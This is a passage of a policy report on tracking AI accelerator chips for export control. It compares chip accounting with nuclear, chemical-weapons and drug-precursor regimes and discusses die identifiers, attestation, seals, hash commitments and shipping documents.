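If each measurement has a standard error of 0.2% and the errors are independent, the four standard errors are 0.20, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.21 tonnes, and the square root of the sum of their squares is about 0.32 tonnes. Chance alone would then produce a gap of at least 0.4 tonnes, in either direction, in about one closing out of five. An inspector couldn't accuse anyone of theft on that evidence, but couldn't rule theft out either. A theft of 0.3 tonnes a year would be very hard to distinguish from measurement error in any single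 year.

When an account tracks separate items, the balance should be exactly zero. The operator should investigate any other result, though the cause may only be a bookkeeping mistake. If a chip warehouse starts with 100,000 accelerators, receives 50,000, ships 45,000 and finds 104,600, then 400 are missing. No physical process could explain the gap, so somebody has moved or scrapped the chips, or made a mistake in the record or the count. Chip accounting can therefore be much stricter than nuclear accounting, even though the equation is the same.

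A large chip account would rarely close at zero on the first attempt, because technicians swap broken cards and forget to record it. An account can also close at zero when chips are missing, for example if 400 are gone and staff count 400 others twice. The closing count should therefore check individual chips against the list as well as compare the totals.

### Uranium in standard cylinders

The closest parallel to shipping chips in standard containers is probably the trade in uranium hexafluoride (UF6), the form in which uranium goes to an enrichment plant. UF6 travels in steel cylinders of a few standard models. *Uranium Hexafluoride (UF6)* (2021), a fact sheet from the World Nuclear Transport Institute, an industry body, describes the 48Y model as about 4 metres long and 1.25 metres across, with room for up to 12,500 kilograms of UF6. A flatrack built to container dimensions carries one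 48Y or four of the smaller 30B cylinders.

There aren't many of these cylinders to follow. White-Horton, Whitaker and colleagues (2013), in *Global Cylinder Identification and Monitoring System*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, estimated that fewer than 20,000 moved between facilities each year. About 9,000 were 48Ys of natural uranium and 7,000 were 30Bs of low-enriched uranium. For comparison, the roughly 1.2 million Nvidia chips estimated for one quarter would fill about 16,700 racks of 72. Each cylinder can hold about 50 kilograms of uranium-235, enough, after further enrichment, for two "significant quantities", the IAEA's yardstick for the material needed to make a bomb.

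Even so, White-Horton and colleagues found that inspectors struggled to track the cylinders. Nameplates were often hard to read, so companies added stickers or wrote on the steel in grease pencil. More than three months could pass before the IAEA noticed that a shipped cylinder hadn't arrived, and in some cases it took up to a year to match a shipment with its receipt. If somebody took a cylinder from a storage yard, inspectors might not find out until the next physical inventory, up to 14 months later. The IAEA didn't monitor empty cylinders, although someone could fill one with undeclared uranium.

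Part of the trouble was that the industry had standardised the cylinder but not its number. WNTI's *UF6 Cylinder Numbering* (2026) explains that each owner chooses its own format, that some owners manage four or more formats at once, and that two cylinders can have the same serial number. The uranium inside has a separate batch number, which may differ between shipper and receiver. Reports to the safeguards authorities include the batch number but usually leave out the cylinder's, so inspectors have to match the two by hand. Dekker's *Uniform identification system for UF6 cylinders* adds that standard business software often can't take the owners' numbers, in which case companies have to assign another code.

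In May 2014 WNTI set up a working group to agree on a common identifier for UF6 cylinders. Charette and Whitaker's *WNTI Working Group on UF6 Cylinder Identification* reports that more than 25 members adopted its plan of work. The identifier has four letters and six digits, and the owner reserves the first three letters with WNTI so that no other owner uses them. This is the freight container format without the check digit, and WNTI notes that it is compatible with BIC's codes. The March 2026 edition lists 17 prefixes besides WNTI's own. The identifier is still only a recommendation. Owners may put an adhesive tag on an existing cylinder, and a company that buys a cylinder may give it a new number.

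A chip register could avoid some of this by giving each chip a number at the factory that stays the same through every resale. It would also need a parent-child record, which links the number of a rack or crate to the numbers of everything inside, so that the sender and receiver don't identify the same goods differently. This is easier to arrange before manufacturers ship millions more chips.

White-Horton and colleagues also sensibly suggested that a receiver should have to confirm a cylinder's arrival within the time a small enrichment plant would need to turn the contents into a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. That gave limits of 30 days for low-enriched uranium and 90 for natural uranium. The same reasoning gives a much shorter limit for a large consignment of chips. On the assumptions that Scher and colleagues used for MIRI's draft treaty, 1,000 diverted H100s could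 reach the banned level of 10²⁴ training operations in about 12 days.

### When importer and exporter disagree

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a version of double entry, in which the sender and the receiver each record the same transfer. The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemical weapons and closely related chemicals with few other uses, while Schedules 2 and 3 include chemicals that industry uses, some in very large quantities. Each year, member states declare how much of each Schedule 2 and 3 chemical they exported to and imported from each country. The treaty's secretariat, at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), compares the exporter's figures with the importer's.

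The exporting and importing states' declarations of chemical transfers usually disagree. According to the OPCW's annual report (2025), the declarations for 2023 covered 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between member states, of which 807 were above the declaration threshold. The two sides' figures didn't match for 567 of these, or 70%, and 89 states were involved. The rate for 2019 was 71%, or 581 out of 817, according to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022). A difference counts as a discrepancy only if it is larger than the declaration threshold, so these aren't rounding errors. The thresholds range from 1 kilogram for the most tightly controlled Schedule 2 chemicals to 30 tonnes for Schedule 3, according to the OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures Regarding the Collection and Declaration* (2017).

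OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists mostly mundane causes for mismatches between exporters' and importers' declarations. Some officials write litres for kilograms, or kilograms for tonnes. "1,500 tonnes" means fifteen hundred tonnes in some countries and one and a half in others. If a shipment leaves in December and arrives in January, the exporter declares it in one year and the importer in the next, which creates a discrepancy in both years. An exporter may name a transit country as the destination, and a government may not know what has entered a free port on its territory.

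Countries also apply different rules. The United Kingdom has no minimum quantity for its declarations, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025), while other countries collect data only on larger shipments. If an exporting country ignores sales by companies below its threshold, its total can be too low even though every company has followed the law. In one OPCW example, this leads the exporting country to declare 1.2 tonnes and the importing country 2.6. The OPCW reviewed the 2015 discrepancies and found that the most common causes were differences in national measures and in how countries collect data.

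So the 70% figure is mainly evidence of poor bookkeeping and should not be read as a diversion rate. But a real diversion would look much like the hundreds of clerical mismatches around it. Some mismatches stay unexplained, and the OPCW's form has an option for a state that has checked its figures and found no error.

Some of these problems wouldn't arise with chips, which don't come in dilute mixtures or in litres, but others would. In another of the OPCW's examples, one country declares 58 tonnes of a mixture and the other declares the two ingredients separately, at 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes. This produces three discrepancies although nothing is missing. Chip declarations could go wrong in the same way if the exporter reported 12 racks and the importer reported 864 accelerators.

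More specific customs codes could help a little. Servers full of accelerators generally share a code with ordinary computers, so trade statistics can't separate them. In 2017 the international customs nomenclature gave the 33 most traded scheduled chemicals their own six-digit codes, but the chemical declarations stayed badly mismatched, so better codes alone are not enough.

Matching individual shipments would probably help more than matching annual totals. The Convention requires both governments to notify the OPCW at least 30 days before any transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical, with an exception for tiny medical quantities of one toxin. Both sides had notified and declared 28 of the 29 such transfers declared for 2023. These transfers are few and unusually sensitive, so this doesn't prove that the method would work for thousands. But matching by shipment does avoid the year-end problem,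 because each record can stay open until the receiver confirms delivery.

It is also much faster than the OPCW's annual declarations. These are due at the end of March the following year, so the OPCW can't compare the exporter's and importer's figures for a January shipment until almost 15 months later, and some states file late. According to a second report by the OPCW (2025), 83 states had declared activities for 2024 by the end of May 2025, and 69 of them had submitted at least part of their declaration on time.

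### Notice before export

Drug precursors are chemicals that traffickers can use to make drugs, but they usually have legal uses too. Acetic anhydride, for example, goes into both heroin and aspirin. Under a 1988 United Nations convention, an importing government can ask for advance notice of shipments of certain precursors. The exporting government then has to send the names of the exporter and importer, the chemical, the quantity, and the expected date and point of entry. The importing government can check whether the buyer exists, holds a licence and has a plausible need for that much of the chemical. If something looks wrong, it can object before the goods leave the exporting country.

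The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which oversees the drug treaties, has run an online system for these notices since 2006. In 2025 more than 190 countries and territories used it to monitor over 34,000 planned shipments, according to UN News (2026). The system helped prevent the diversion of 3 tons of a fentanyl precursor in March 2025, according to a UN Ukraine press release. It works only if someone in the importing government reads the notices in time to object.

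Notices could suit chips well because a purchase is easy to check against the buyer's facilities. If a new company in Malaysia orders 10,000 H100s, the Malaysian authorities can find out whether it has a building with enough electricity to run them. American export officials are less likely to know this, but under the low-volume licence exception, exporters sent their notices to BIS, not to the buyer's government.

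The workload looks manageable. If Nvidia ships 1.2 million chips a quarter in consignments averaging 200, that makes 24,000 notices a year, fewer than the precursor system handles. Shipments that cross several borders would add to the total. The INCB also runs a voluntary version of that system for chemicals outside international control. A similar system for chips could cover models just below a legal limit, such as AMD's MI325X.

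A smuggler who already has the chips in Malaysia won't file a notice before sending them to China. But if the law required a notice for every export, including re-exports, exporting accelerators without one would be illegal whatever the destination, just as exporting them outside a compulsory standard box would be. The transit country's government would have to be willing to enforce this, and it may prefer the trade. The precursor system has an advantage here, since few governments want to be known for supplying drug traffickers.

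### What a chip account can take over

A chip account could combine notice before export, double entry and periodic closing counts. For example, a Malaysian data centre might start the quarter with 10,000 accelerators and order 2,000 more. The exporter sends a notice with the chips' serial numbers, and the Malaysian authorities check the buyer. The manufacturer records the shipment, the data centre separately records the receipt, and an official compares the two lists. The data centre later returns 300 chips for repair, and both sides record that too. The book inventory is then 11,700. At the end of the quarter, inspectors count 11,650 chips, 50 fewer than the books show.

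The notice might have exposed a fake buyer, and the double entry would have revealed any chips that went missing on the way from the factory. Neither would have caught the 50 that disappeared after delivery. Double entry also fails if the two parties collude, and a smuggler's shell company will confirm that everything has arrived. The closing count therefore probably matters most, although it is the most expensive of the three because somebody has to visit.

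The grain trade's half-percent tolerance would be too loose for this account. Half a percent of 11,700 is 58 chips, so a loss of 50 would be within the tolerance. Those 50 would be worth about $1.5 million at $30,000 each, and if they were H100s they would make a cluster three times the size MIRI's draft treaty would allow without monitoring. Unlike grain, chips don't dry out or blow away, so there is no physical reason to allow any shortage. It would be reasonable instead to allow staff some time, perhaps a few days, to find a misplaced card or correct an entry.

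Treating lots as interchangeable would be just as damaging. If the inspectors checked only the model and the total, the manager could borrow 50 accelerators of the same model from another site on the day of the count. The inspectors would find 11,700 chips, matching the books. They would have to compare the serial numbers with the list to discover that 50 of the chips belonged elsewhere.

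## Marking and sealing each unit

Comparing serial numbers won't expose the manager's 50 borrowed accelerators if he can print labels with the missing numbers and stick them on the borrowed units. The identity therefore has to be hard to separate from the chip. An accelerator can have four kinds of identity.

| Identity | Who can read it | Does the chip need power? | How hard is it to alter? |
|---|---|---|---|
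| Identifier in the die | Someone with an adapter and access to the board's test pins | Yes | Hard, because the fuses that store it only work once |
| Printed serial number | Anyone who can see the label | No | Easy |
| Attestation key | Nobody can read the key, but anyone with the right certificate can check its signature, even from abroad | Yes, with its software running | Hard, though a well-equipped laboratory might copy it |
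| Physical fingerprint | Someone who can run a program on the chip and has its earlier measurements | Yes, with the program running | There is no stored number to alter, but an imitation may be possible |

### The identifier in the die

While a die is still part of the wafer, test equipment can burn in a number, usually called an electronic chip ID (ECID). The 2013 engineering standard IEEE 1149.1 gives this number a common format. According to IEEE-USA InSight, the number records the factory, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. This helps manufacturers because when a chip fails a later test, engineers can trace the fault back to how the factory made the wafer (Electronic Products & Technology, 2017).

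The number is stored in fuses, one for each binary digit, and nobody can restore a blown fuse. Naci Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, notes that an attacker could spoil the number by blowing more fuses but couldn't write any number he liked. For example, 0100 can become 0101 but never 0010. If those digits give the die's column on the wafer, changing 0100 to 0101 moves the die from column 4 to column 5 and gives it its neighbour's identity. A manufacturer could prevent this by also storing a count of the identifier's unblown fuses. Blowing another of those fuses lowers the true count, but the stored count can only go up, so the two would no longer match.

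To write a completely different number, a forger would have to strip the packaging off each chip, rebuild the circuit with a focused ion beam (a machine that cuts and deposits material on a microscopic scale), and repackage the chip well enough to pass inspection.

Reading the identifier requires an adapter connected to a few test pins on the circuit board. IEEE-USA InSight put the price of the tools at under $250. The inspector has to open the server but not the chip's package. At five minutes per chip, the 11,700 chips in the Malaysian example would take 975 hours, so inspectors would probably read only a sample. They would also need the owner's help. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that recent Nvidia chips disable this test connection in confidential mode, a setting that protects customers' data by encrypting it.

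### The printed serial number

Everyday records will probably depend on printed numbers, because warehouse staff can scan one in a second without switching anything on. But a printed number is also the easiest identifier to fake. IEEE-USA InSight describes counterfeiters who erase the ink on cheap chips and mark them as better ones, and a Florida firm that sold over $15 million worth of re-marked chips to the US Defense Department. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers moved labels from real servers to dummy servers.

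In an assembled server, a heat sink covers the marking on the accelerator, so an official would normally see only the label on the chassis, which identifies the server. The register should link each printed number to the identifiers in the dies. An inspector who opens a few servers and reads both the printed numbers and the die identifiers can then find a swapped label.

### The attestation key

Attestation lets a chip prove its identity with a secret key. Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each of its recent data centre GPUs at manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host computer. To check a chip, an inspector sends it a fresh random number. The chip uses its key to sign a report that includes the number, and the inspector checks the signature against a certificate from Nvidia. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues describe an Nvidia service that checks the signature and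 also compares the report with reference values for the chip's hardware and firmware.

An official in Washington could check a server in Malaysia this way without travelling, if the operator ran the software. But the check relies on Nvidia's certificates, and another government might not trust an American company to say which keys are genuine.

A valid signature shows that someone has the key, which usually means they have the chip. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "sophisticated physical attacks" among the threats that Nvidia's confidential mode isn't meant to stop. An attacker who copied the key could use a computer in Malaysia to produce signatures for an accelerator in China. Maarten Bron of Keysight, a maker of test equipment, warns in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that someone could also extract the secrets from discarded hardware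 and use them to give another GPU a false identity.

Chips that nobody has tampered with can also fail the check. Nvidia repairs some chips of the H100's generation by blowing fuses that switch off faulty memory channels. According to an Nvidia advisory, this changes the measurements in the report, so attestation may fail. An inspector should retest a chip that fails once.

### Fingerprints from manufacturing differences

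No two chips are physically identical, because materials and manufacturing steps vary slightly. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tried to identify Nvidia H200s by these differences. Their program has the many small processors on a chip add 1 to a shared counter at the same time, and it records the value each processor found there. The order in which the processors reach the counter varies from chip to chip, and the list of recorded values is the fingerprint.

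The program also takes a starting number, or seed, which changes the race. Without one, an owner could save the chip's fingerprint, move the chip and send the saved fingerprint at the next check. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many secret seeds, and inspectors would use a different one of those seeds for each check.

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s through a cloud service and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, which gave 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds. They stored eight runs out of every ten and looked for the closest stored match to each of the other two. They identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run and 100% of the time from the better match in a pair of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100% for the pairs.

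This is a promising result for 24 chips, but an error rate of 1.2% would mean misidentifying about 140 of the 11,700 chips in Malaysia. The rate would probably be higher there, because each run could be matched to thousands of wrong chips instead of 23. More runs would help, as would checking only whether a chip matches the identity on its label, which is easier than picking it out of the whole register.

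Tee and Happel haven't shown that the fingerprint survives shipping, restarts and changes in temperature, or that a skilled opponent couldn't simulate it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports that a different kind of fingerprint barely changed while two Nvidia chips ran under heavy load, which is somewhat encouraging on stability. But the two chips were different models, so the test doesn't show that the method can tell apart two chips of the same model. No one recorded fingerprints at the factory for the millions of accelerators already sold.

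### Scanning a sealed case instead of its contents

Checking every chip at every warehouse would be too slow. The medicine trade has the same problem with packages of pills. A 2013 US law requires manufacturers to put a serial number on each package of certain prescription medicines, and on each case of identical packages. *Enhanced Drug Distribution Security at the Package Level* (2024), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains how companies can link the package numbers to the case numbers.

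The packer scans every package that goes into a case and stores the package numbers under the case number. This parent-child record lets a wholesaler scan only the case and treat everything listed under it as received. The FDA calls this "inference" and recommends it only while the original seal from the manufacturer or repackager is intact. For chips, one scan of a sealed rack could account for 72 accelerators.

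If a case arrives with a broken seal, the buyer should treat the contents as suspect and stop relying on the list. The FDA makes an exception when an official has opened the case for inspection and documented it. Chip shipments would need the same exception, or every customs inspection would make a legitimate shipment look suspicious.

Inference also repeats any mistake made at packing. If the packer lists eight accelerators but installs seven, every later scan of the crate will show eight. In the FDA's example, the record lists ten bottles but only nine arrive. The buyer should not resell the goods until the two companies have explained the difference, and should resolve it within ten business days.

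According to Healthcare Packaging, neither American nor European medicine law explicitly requires parent-child records, which link each container to the items inside it, though companies need them in practice. A law on chips should probably require them, because some sellers would rather nobody could trace what is in a crate.

### Opening, splitting and repacking a lot

Suppose lot A is a sealed shipment of ten servers, or 80 accelerators. A distributor in Singapore has sold six of the servers to one customer and four to another. The distributor should:

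1. Compare the seal's number with the record and look for damage, then cut the seal and record who cut it and when.
2. Scan all ten servers and compare them with the list for lot A.
3. Record that these ten servers have left lot A, and retire its number.
4. Pack six servers as lot B and four as lot C, scanning each one as it goes in.
5. Seal both lots and add the new seal numbers to their records.
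6. Record the two shipments.

Packing should be recorded before shipping. GS1, the organisation behind retail barcodes, publishes a standard for such records and points out that if a shipping record names only a pallet, nobody can tell what was on it without the earlier packing record. Walmart's *Aggregation event* adds that each level of packing needs its own record, so packing a server into a crate and loading the crate into a container require two records.

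The GS1 format also allows a shortcut that a chip register shouldn't accept. According to GS1 Germany, a company that doesn't know what was in a package can record the unpacking without listing the contents, and the missing list is taken to mean that everything came out. If thieves had already taken one of the ten servers in lot A, the record would still show ten coming out.

If the distributor forgets step 3, the same ten servers appear in lot A and in the new lots, and the record shows 160 accelerators instead of 80. Software can prevent this by not allowing a server to be in two lots at once.

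A missed scan in step 4 is worse. If a worker puts the fourth server into lot C without scanning it, the customer scans the lot number, records three servers and receives four. The distributor's books still list a loose server in the warehouse, so at the next count the distributor is eight accelerators short and looks responsible. The customer could sell the extra eight without creating a shortage in its own books.

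The customer would have found the fourth server by scanning each one on arrival. It would be sensible to allow staff to infer a shipment's contents while goods are moving and require a full scan at the data centre, where staff have to unpack the servers anyway.

### What an intact seal proves

The reliability of any inference drawn from a seal depends on how good the seal is. ISO's *Freight containers* (2013), the international standard for mechanical seals, defines three grades. An indicative seal gives no real protection, and a person can break it by hand or with simple snips. A security seal gives modest protection. A high-security seal, usually a steel bolt or cable, generally takes bolt cutters or cable cutters to remove. Laboratories grade seals by pulling, bending, shearing and striking them, according to Port Technology's *Seal in your status for C-TPAT and AEO*.

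Anyone can buy bolt cutters, so even the best grade of seal mainly provides evidence of tampering, and only if somebody inspects it on arrival. An intact seal with the right number is good evidence that nobody has opened the container's doors since the sender fitted it. It doesn't show that the sender packed what's on the list, or that nobody cut through a wall of the container. A thief with access to spare seals could also fit a new one and change the number in the record. This is why ISO notes that seals work only if companies store them properly, account for them and document their use.

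*Container Security Seal Standards*, a customer guide from the shipping line Ocean Network Express, says that containers arriving in the United States or Canada must have high-security seals, but much of the trade in accelerators goes by air. Cummins' *CTPAT Job Aid Seal Security Procedures* (2021), the company's guide to an American customs programme, calls for the same grade of seal on air cargo containers that can take one, and for tamper-resistant or tamper-evident packing on other air cargo. A shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia may fall outside both sets of rules, so a chip register would need rules of its own.

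A transport seal can't protect the accelerators after delivery because the buyer has to cut it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an enclosure that could stay on. A circuit derives a secret key from tiny manufacturing differences in the enclosure and uses it to encrypt information inside. Drilling through the wall changes the enclosure, so the circuit can no longer produce the key and the information becomes unreadable. This design could tie the seal to the chip's identity, but technicians would need an authorised way to make repairs.

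### Committing the manufacturer to its list

To check any of these marks, inspectors need a trustworthy original list to compare it with. If a smuggler got someone at the factory to delete a chip from the list, an inspector who later found the chip would have nothing to match it to. Cankaya takes this threat seriously because Taiwanese authorities detained three people in August 2025 over the alleged theft of TSMC's manufacturing secrets. He reasons that insiders who can photograph secrets might also be able to edit a database.

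He proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic commitment to its list of chip identifiers, which would fix the list without revealing it. The method uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short number. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find different data that gives the same number. A toy version that can be worked out on paper divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. In this example, TSMC has made four chips, and an insider later changes one identifier from 4022 to 4029.

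| Step | Original list | Altered list |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | 4017, 4018, 4022, 4031 | 4017, 4018, 4029, 4031 |
| Hash each one | 40, 41, 45, 54 | 40, 41, 52, 54 |
| Join the hashes in pairs and hash again | 4041 → 64 and 4554 → 92 | 4041 → 64 and 5254 → 16 |
| Join those two and hash again | 6492 → 90 | 6416 → 14 |

TSMC would publish only the last number, which is the root of the tree. Anyone who later received the altered list would calculate 14 instead of the published 90 and know that the list had changed. With only 97 possible results, a forger could soon find another list that gives 90. A real function such as SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, which makes the search hopeless.

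TSMC could also prove that one chip was on the list without revealing the rest of the list. For chip 4022, it would give the inspector only the hashes 54 and 64, which the inspector could use to work up to 90. For a batch of a million chips, this would take only 20 hashes. Die identifiers follow a pattern, so TSMC should add a random number to each one before hashing it. Otherwise, outsiders could guess the identifiers of neighbouring chips.

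Cankaya wants TSMC to publish a new root with each batch of chips, which would cost almost nothing, and to start soon, because people will trust a commitment more if it predates any dispute.

Some of his case is inference. Despite the confident title, he writes that TSMC has such a record "in all likelihood" and that he would be surprised if its chips had no identifiers, and he cites no confirmation from TSMC. The guess is reasonable, since a factory needs this information to find faults, and SC Magazine's *Detecting and reducing counterfeit chips* reports that die identifiers have become popular in complex chips such as processors, though they are far from universal. Even if TSMC has a complete list of dies, it wouldn't be a list of finished accelerators, because some dies fail after the wafer test and a B200 contains two. Somebody would have to add parent-child records from the packaging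 stage, linking each accelerator to its dies.

The commitment can't show that the original list was complete. If the factory had made a fifth chip, 4035, and left it off, the root would still be 90, and an inspector would discover the omission only by finding that chip. Cankaya considers this far-fetched, because TSMC would have had to make secret chips, unnoticed, before governments had much reason to want them. That is a fair answer for chips already made but a weaker one for future batches, because once governments rely on the list, there will be a reason to keep chips off it.

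The root also does not depend on where a chip went. It is 90 whether chip 4022 is in Texas or Shanghai. Cankaya accepts that tracing where a chip went is harder, and cites a 2019 proposal by Zhang and Guin in which every company that handles a chip signs the chip's identifier when passing it on.

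## Recording a shipment from factory to data centre

Tracing a chip requires a record each time it changes hands. Exporters, airlines and customs brokers already produce a lot of paperwork, and building on it would be cheaper than inventing a new system.

Suppose a server maker in Texas sells ten racks of 72 accelerators, or 720 chips, to a Malaysian company with a data centre in Johor. At $30,000 a chip, the shipment is worth about $21.6 million. It weighs 14 tonnes before packing and travels by air.

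### The papers for ten racks

The server maker needs an export licence before anything ships. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, requires one for Malaysia and four other countries because they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Six more documents follow the licence.

| Paper | Who makes it | What it counts | Who normally sees it |
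|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | BIS, from the server maker's application | Racks and their value, as a maximum | The exporter, BIS and the agencies that review applications |
| Commercial invoice and packing list | Server maker | Racks and their price | Buyer, freight forwarder, customs at both ends |
| Electronic export filing | Server maker or its freight forwarder | Machines, weight and value under a customs code | BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs |
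| Air waybill | Airline or freight forwarder | Crates and their weight | Shipper, airline, consignee and customs |
| Import entry | Buyer or its customs broker | Machines and value under a customs code | Malaysian customs |
| Warehouse receipt | Warehouse in Johor | Crates received | Warehouse and buyer |
| Inventory log | Data centre staff | Racks, servers or chips, as the company prefers | The company |

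The export filing is the closest thing to an official record of the shipment. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain that the exporter or its forwarder must submit it through the government's Automated Export System before the goods leave. Once the system accepts the filing, it issues an Internal Transaction Number as proof. These filings aren't public, so an outside auditor would need the government's help to check one. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving accredited auditors secure access, though the United States has no system for accrediting them yet.

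No one sees all seven documents. BIS has the licence and the export filing, Malaysian customs has the import entry, and neither has the other's documents or the data centre's inventory log.

Many racks don't pass through the United States. If the server maker had built these in Taiwan and flown them straight to Johor, there would be no US export filing, because the system covers goods leaving the United States. The sale would still need a US licence. According to National Law Review, a foreign-made chip that is subject to American rules stays subject to them when built into a foreign-made server. BIS would know it had approved ten racks, but it wouldn't receive a filing when they left Taiwan.

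### No field for a chip's serial number

None of the standard US filings for this shipment requires the chips' serial numbers. The Census Bureau's Foreign Trade Regulations set out what goes into the export filing, including the parties, the destination, the customs code, the quantity, the weight, the value and any licence number. Exporters must give an identification number for every used car they ship, but not for accelerators. The container's seal number is optional.

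The quantity declared for computers is the number of machines, so the server maker could correctly declare ten without mentioning the 720 accelerators inside them. A separate export control code would show that the machines contain advanced chips, but not how many.

The November 2026 rule adds a broader monthly report for shipments to American-owned recipients in the same five countries, which don't need a licence. According to National Law Review, the report must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product name and stock code, the TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS could use these reports to add up the computing power that American companies receive in Malaysia each month. But every rack of the same model has the same stock code, so the code can't identify an individual rack.

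Serial numbers would be easy to add. A manufacturer already needs to know what it put in each rack to handle warranty repairs, and a list of 720 numbers is a very small file. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so commenters could propose adding them.

A list of serial numbers would make the papers more useful after a rack was diverted, though it wouldn't prevent the diversion. If one of the ten racks turned up in Shenzhen, investigators could trace it to this sale and start with the people who handled it. With only "ten racks" on file, they couldn't tell it from any other rack of the same model.

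### When nine racks arrive

Suppose that only nine racks, holding 648 chips, end up in the data centre. What happened to the tenth rack determines which comparison reveals the shortfall.

| What happened to the tenth rack | Comparison that exposes it | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|
| It disappeared on the way | Ten crates on the air waybill, nine on the warehouse receipt | The day of arrival |
| The exporter sent it elsewhere but declared ten for Malaysia | Ten machines on the US export filing, nine on the air waybill or import entry | Departure, if US customs checks the waybill |
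| The buyer received it and sold it on | Ten crates on the warehouse receipt, nine racks at a physical count | The next inspection |

The first case needs little monitoring, because a buyer who has paid over $2 million for a rack will complain if it doesn't arrive. Airlines sometimes split a consignment between flights, so an officer shouldn't treat a partial delivery as a theft until the later flights have landed.

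To detect the second case, someone has to compare documents from different sources. US customs could do this on the day of the flight by checking the export filing against the airline's cargo list. If it doesn't, the discrepancy could next be found when the Malaysian import entry shows nine machines, but the two governments would have to exchange records. Checking the licence wouldn't reveal the discrepancy because a licence only sets a maximum. An exporter with permission for ten racks may ship nine now and the last one later.

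The third case is the closest to how smugglers usually work and the hardest to detect from the documents. Every document up to the warehouse receipt correctly lists ten racks. The inventory log is the first that should show nine, but the company that sold the missing rack controls the log and can leave the rack in it or list it as away for repair. BIS couldn't find the discrepancy in its own files because, as Avellar and Grunewald note, its licences and filings record cumulative shipments, not what is on site now. US record-keeping rules don't generally require inventory logs.

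An outsider would therefore have to count the racks. If an inspector comes once a year, a missing rack could go unnoticed for almost twelve months. The rack would hold about 180 H100-equivalents if its chips were comparable to B200s. On the assumptions behind MIRI's draft treaty, that is enough to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ training operations in about nine weeks.

As in the chemical declarations, different units can also make records disagree when nothing is missing. Each of Nvidia's 72-chip racks contains 18 trays, so if customs records a shipment of ten racks as ten machines, a data centre that logs trays will list 180 entries. An official would need the parent-child records to match the trays to the racks.

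### Who sold the racks, and who is liable

In the example, the server maker sells straight to the data centre company. Avellar and Grunewald describe several other channels. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and some from server builders such as Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro. Others buy through distributors, only a few of which are large, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. Distributors rarely sell to the final customer. They usually supply resellers, a much larger group of small firms around the world.

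Each extra sale makes the end user harder to identify. If the racks go from the server maker to a distributor, then to a reseller and then to the data centre, there are three invoices, and the server maker sees only the first. The export filing has a field for the type of consignee, and "reseller" is one of the permitted answers. Officials who see that answer know the racks may move on, but not where.

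Suppose the reseller in Johor sends the tenth rack to China without a licence. It has broken US law even if it has no office or staff in the United States, because the American position is that "the law follows the goods". BIS can impose a civil penalty on a foreign company by itself. A criminal case requires an indictment, and then another country must hand over the accused. Investigators would probably also need Malaysia's cooperation to see the reseller's books.

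The distributor and the server maker aren't responsible for the diversion unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller intended it. US export rules define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that this was so, and officials can infer that awareness from deliberate avoidance of the facts. Certain warning signs, known as red flags, create a duty to ask questions, such as a customer ordering equipment that is unsuitable for the place where it says it will install it. A company can't protect itself by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the chips are for.

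The knowledge standard can discourage sellers from keeping records. A server maker that tracked every rack after delivery would discover some diversions, and could become liable if it kept supplying the reseller. It can lower that risk by recording only what the law requires. The ban on deliberate ignorance limits this, but investigators would find it much easier to prove deliberate ignorance against a company that ignored a warning than against one that failed to build a tracking system. Governments that want better records from sellers will probably have to require them.

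The November 2026 rule partly achieves that. It requires a licence for transfers within Malaysia as well as exports to it, so the reseller may need permission to supply a different end user even if the racks never leave Johor. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule's separate limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies also covers a change of use after the original export, whether or not the current holder was a party to that sale.

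Under this rental limit, exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, and must warn the buyer that a later change to a restricted use needs approval. National Law Review describes a data centre's refusal to provide enough information as a red flag that the exporter has to resolve before proceeding. Katten goes further, advising suppliers that the law then presumes they know of a prohibited use.

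### Why document checks rate low

Avellar and Grunewald propose using existing shipping and sales records to trace a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to their final building. A checker would first compare the licence with the invoice, purchase order and export filing, and then with the airline's tracking data, the air waybill and the warehouse's records. BIS already has the legal authority to do this, but Avellar and Grunewald couldn't establish how systematically it does so. They suggest an online platform where language models would do much of the reading.

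Even so, Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks "Low" for effectiveness, meaning that a smuggler with moderate resources, acting alone, could defeat them. Of the ten methods they assess, the only other one rated "Low" is checking whether a customer's stated use fits its line of business. The ratings are their own judgement and don't come from tests.

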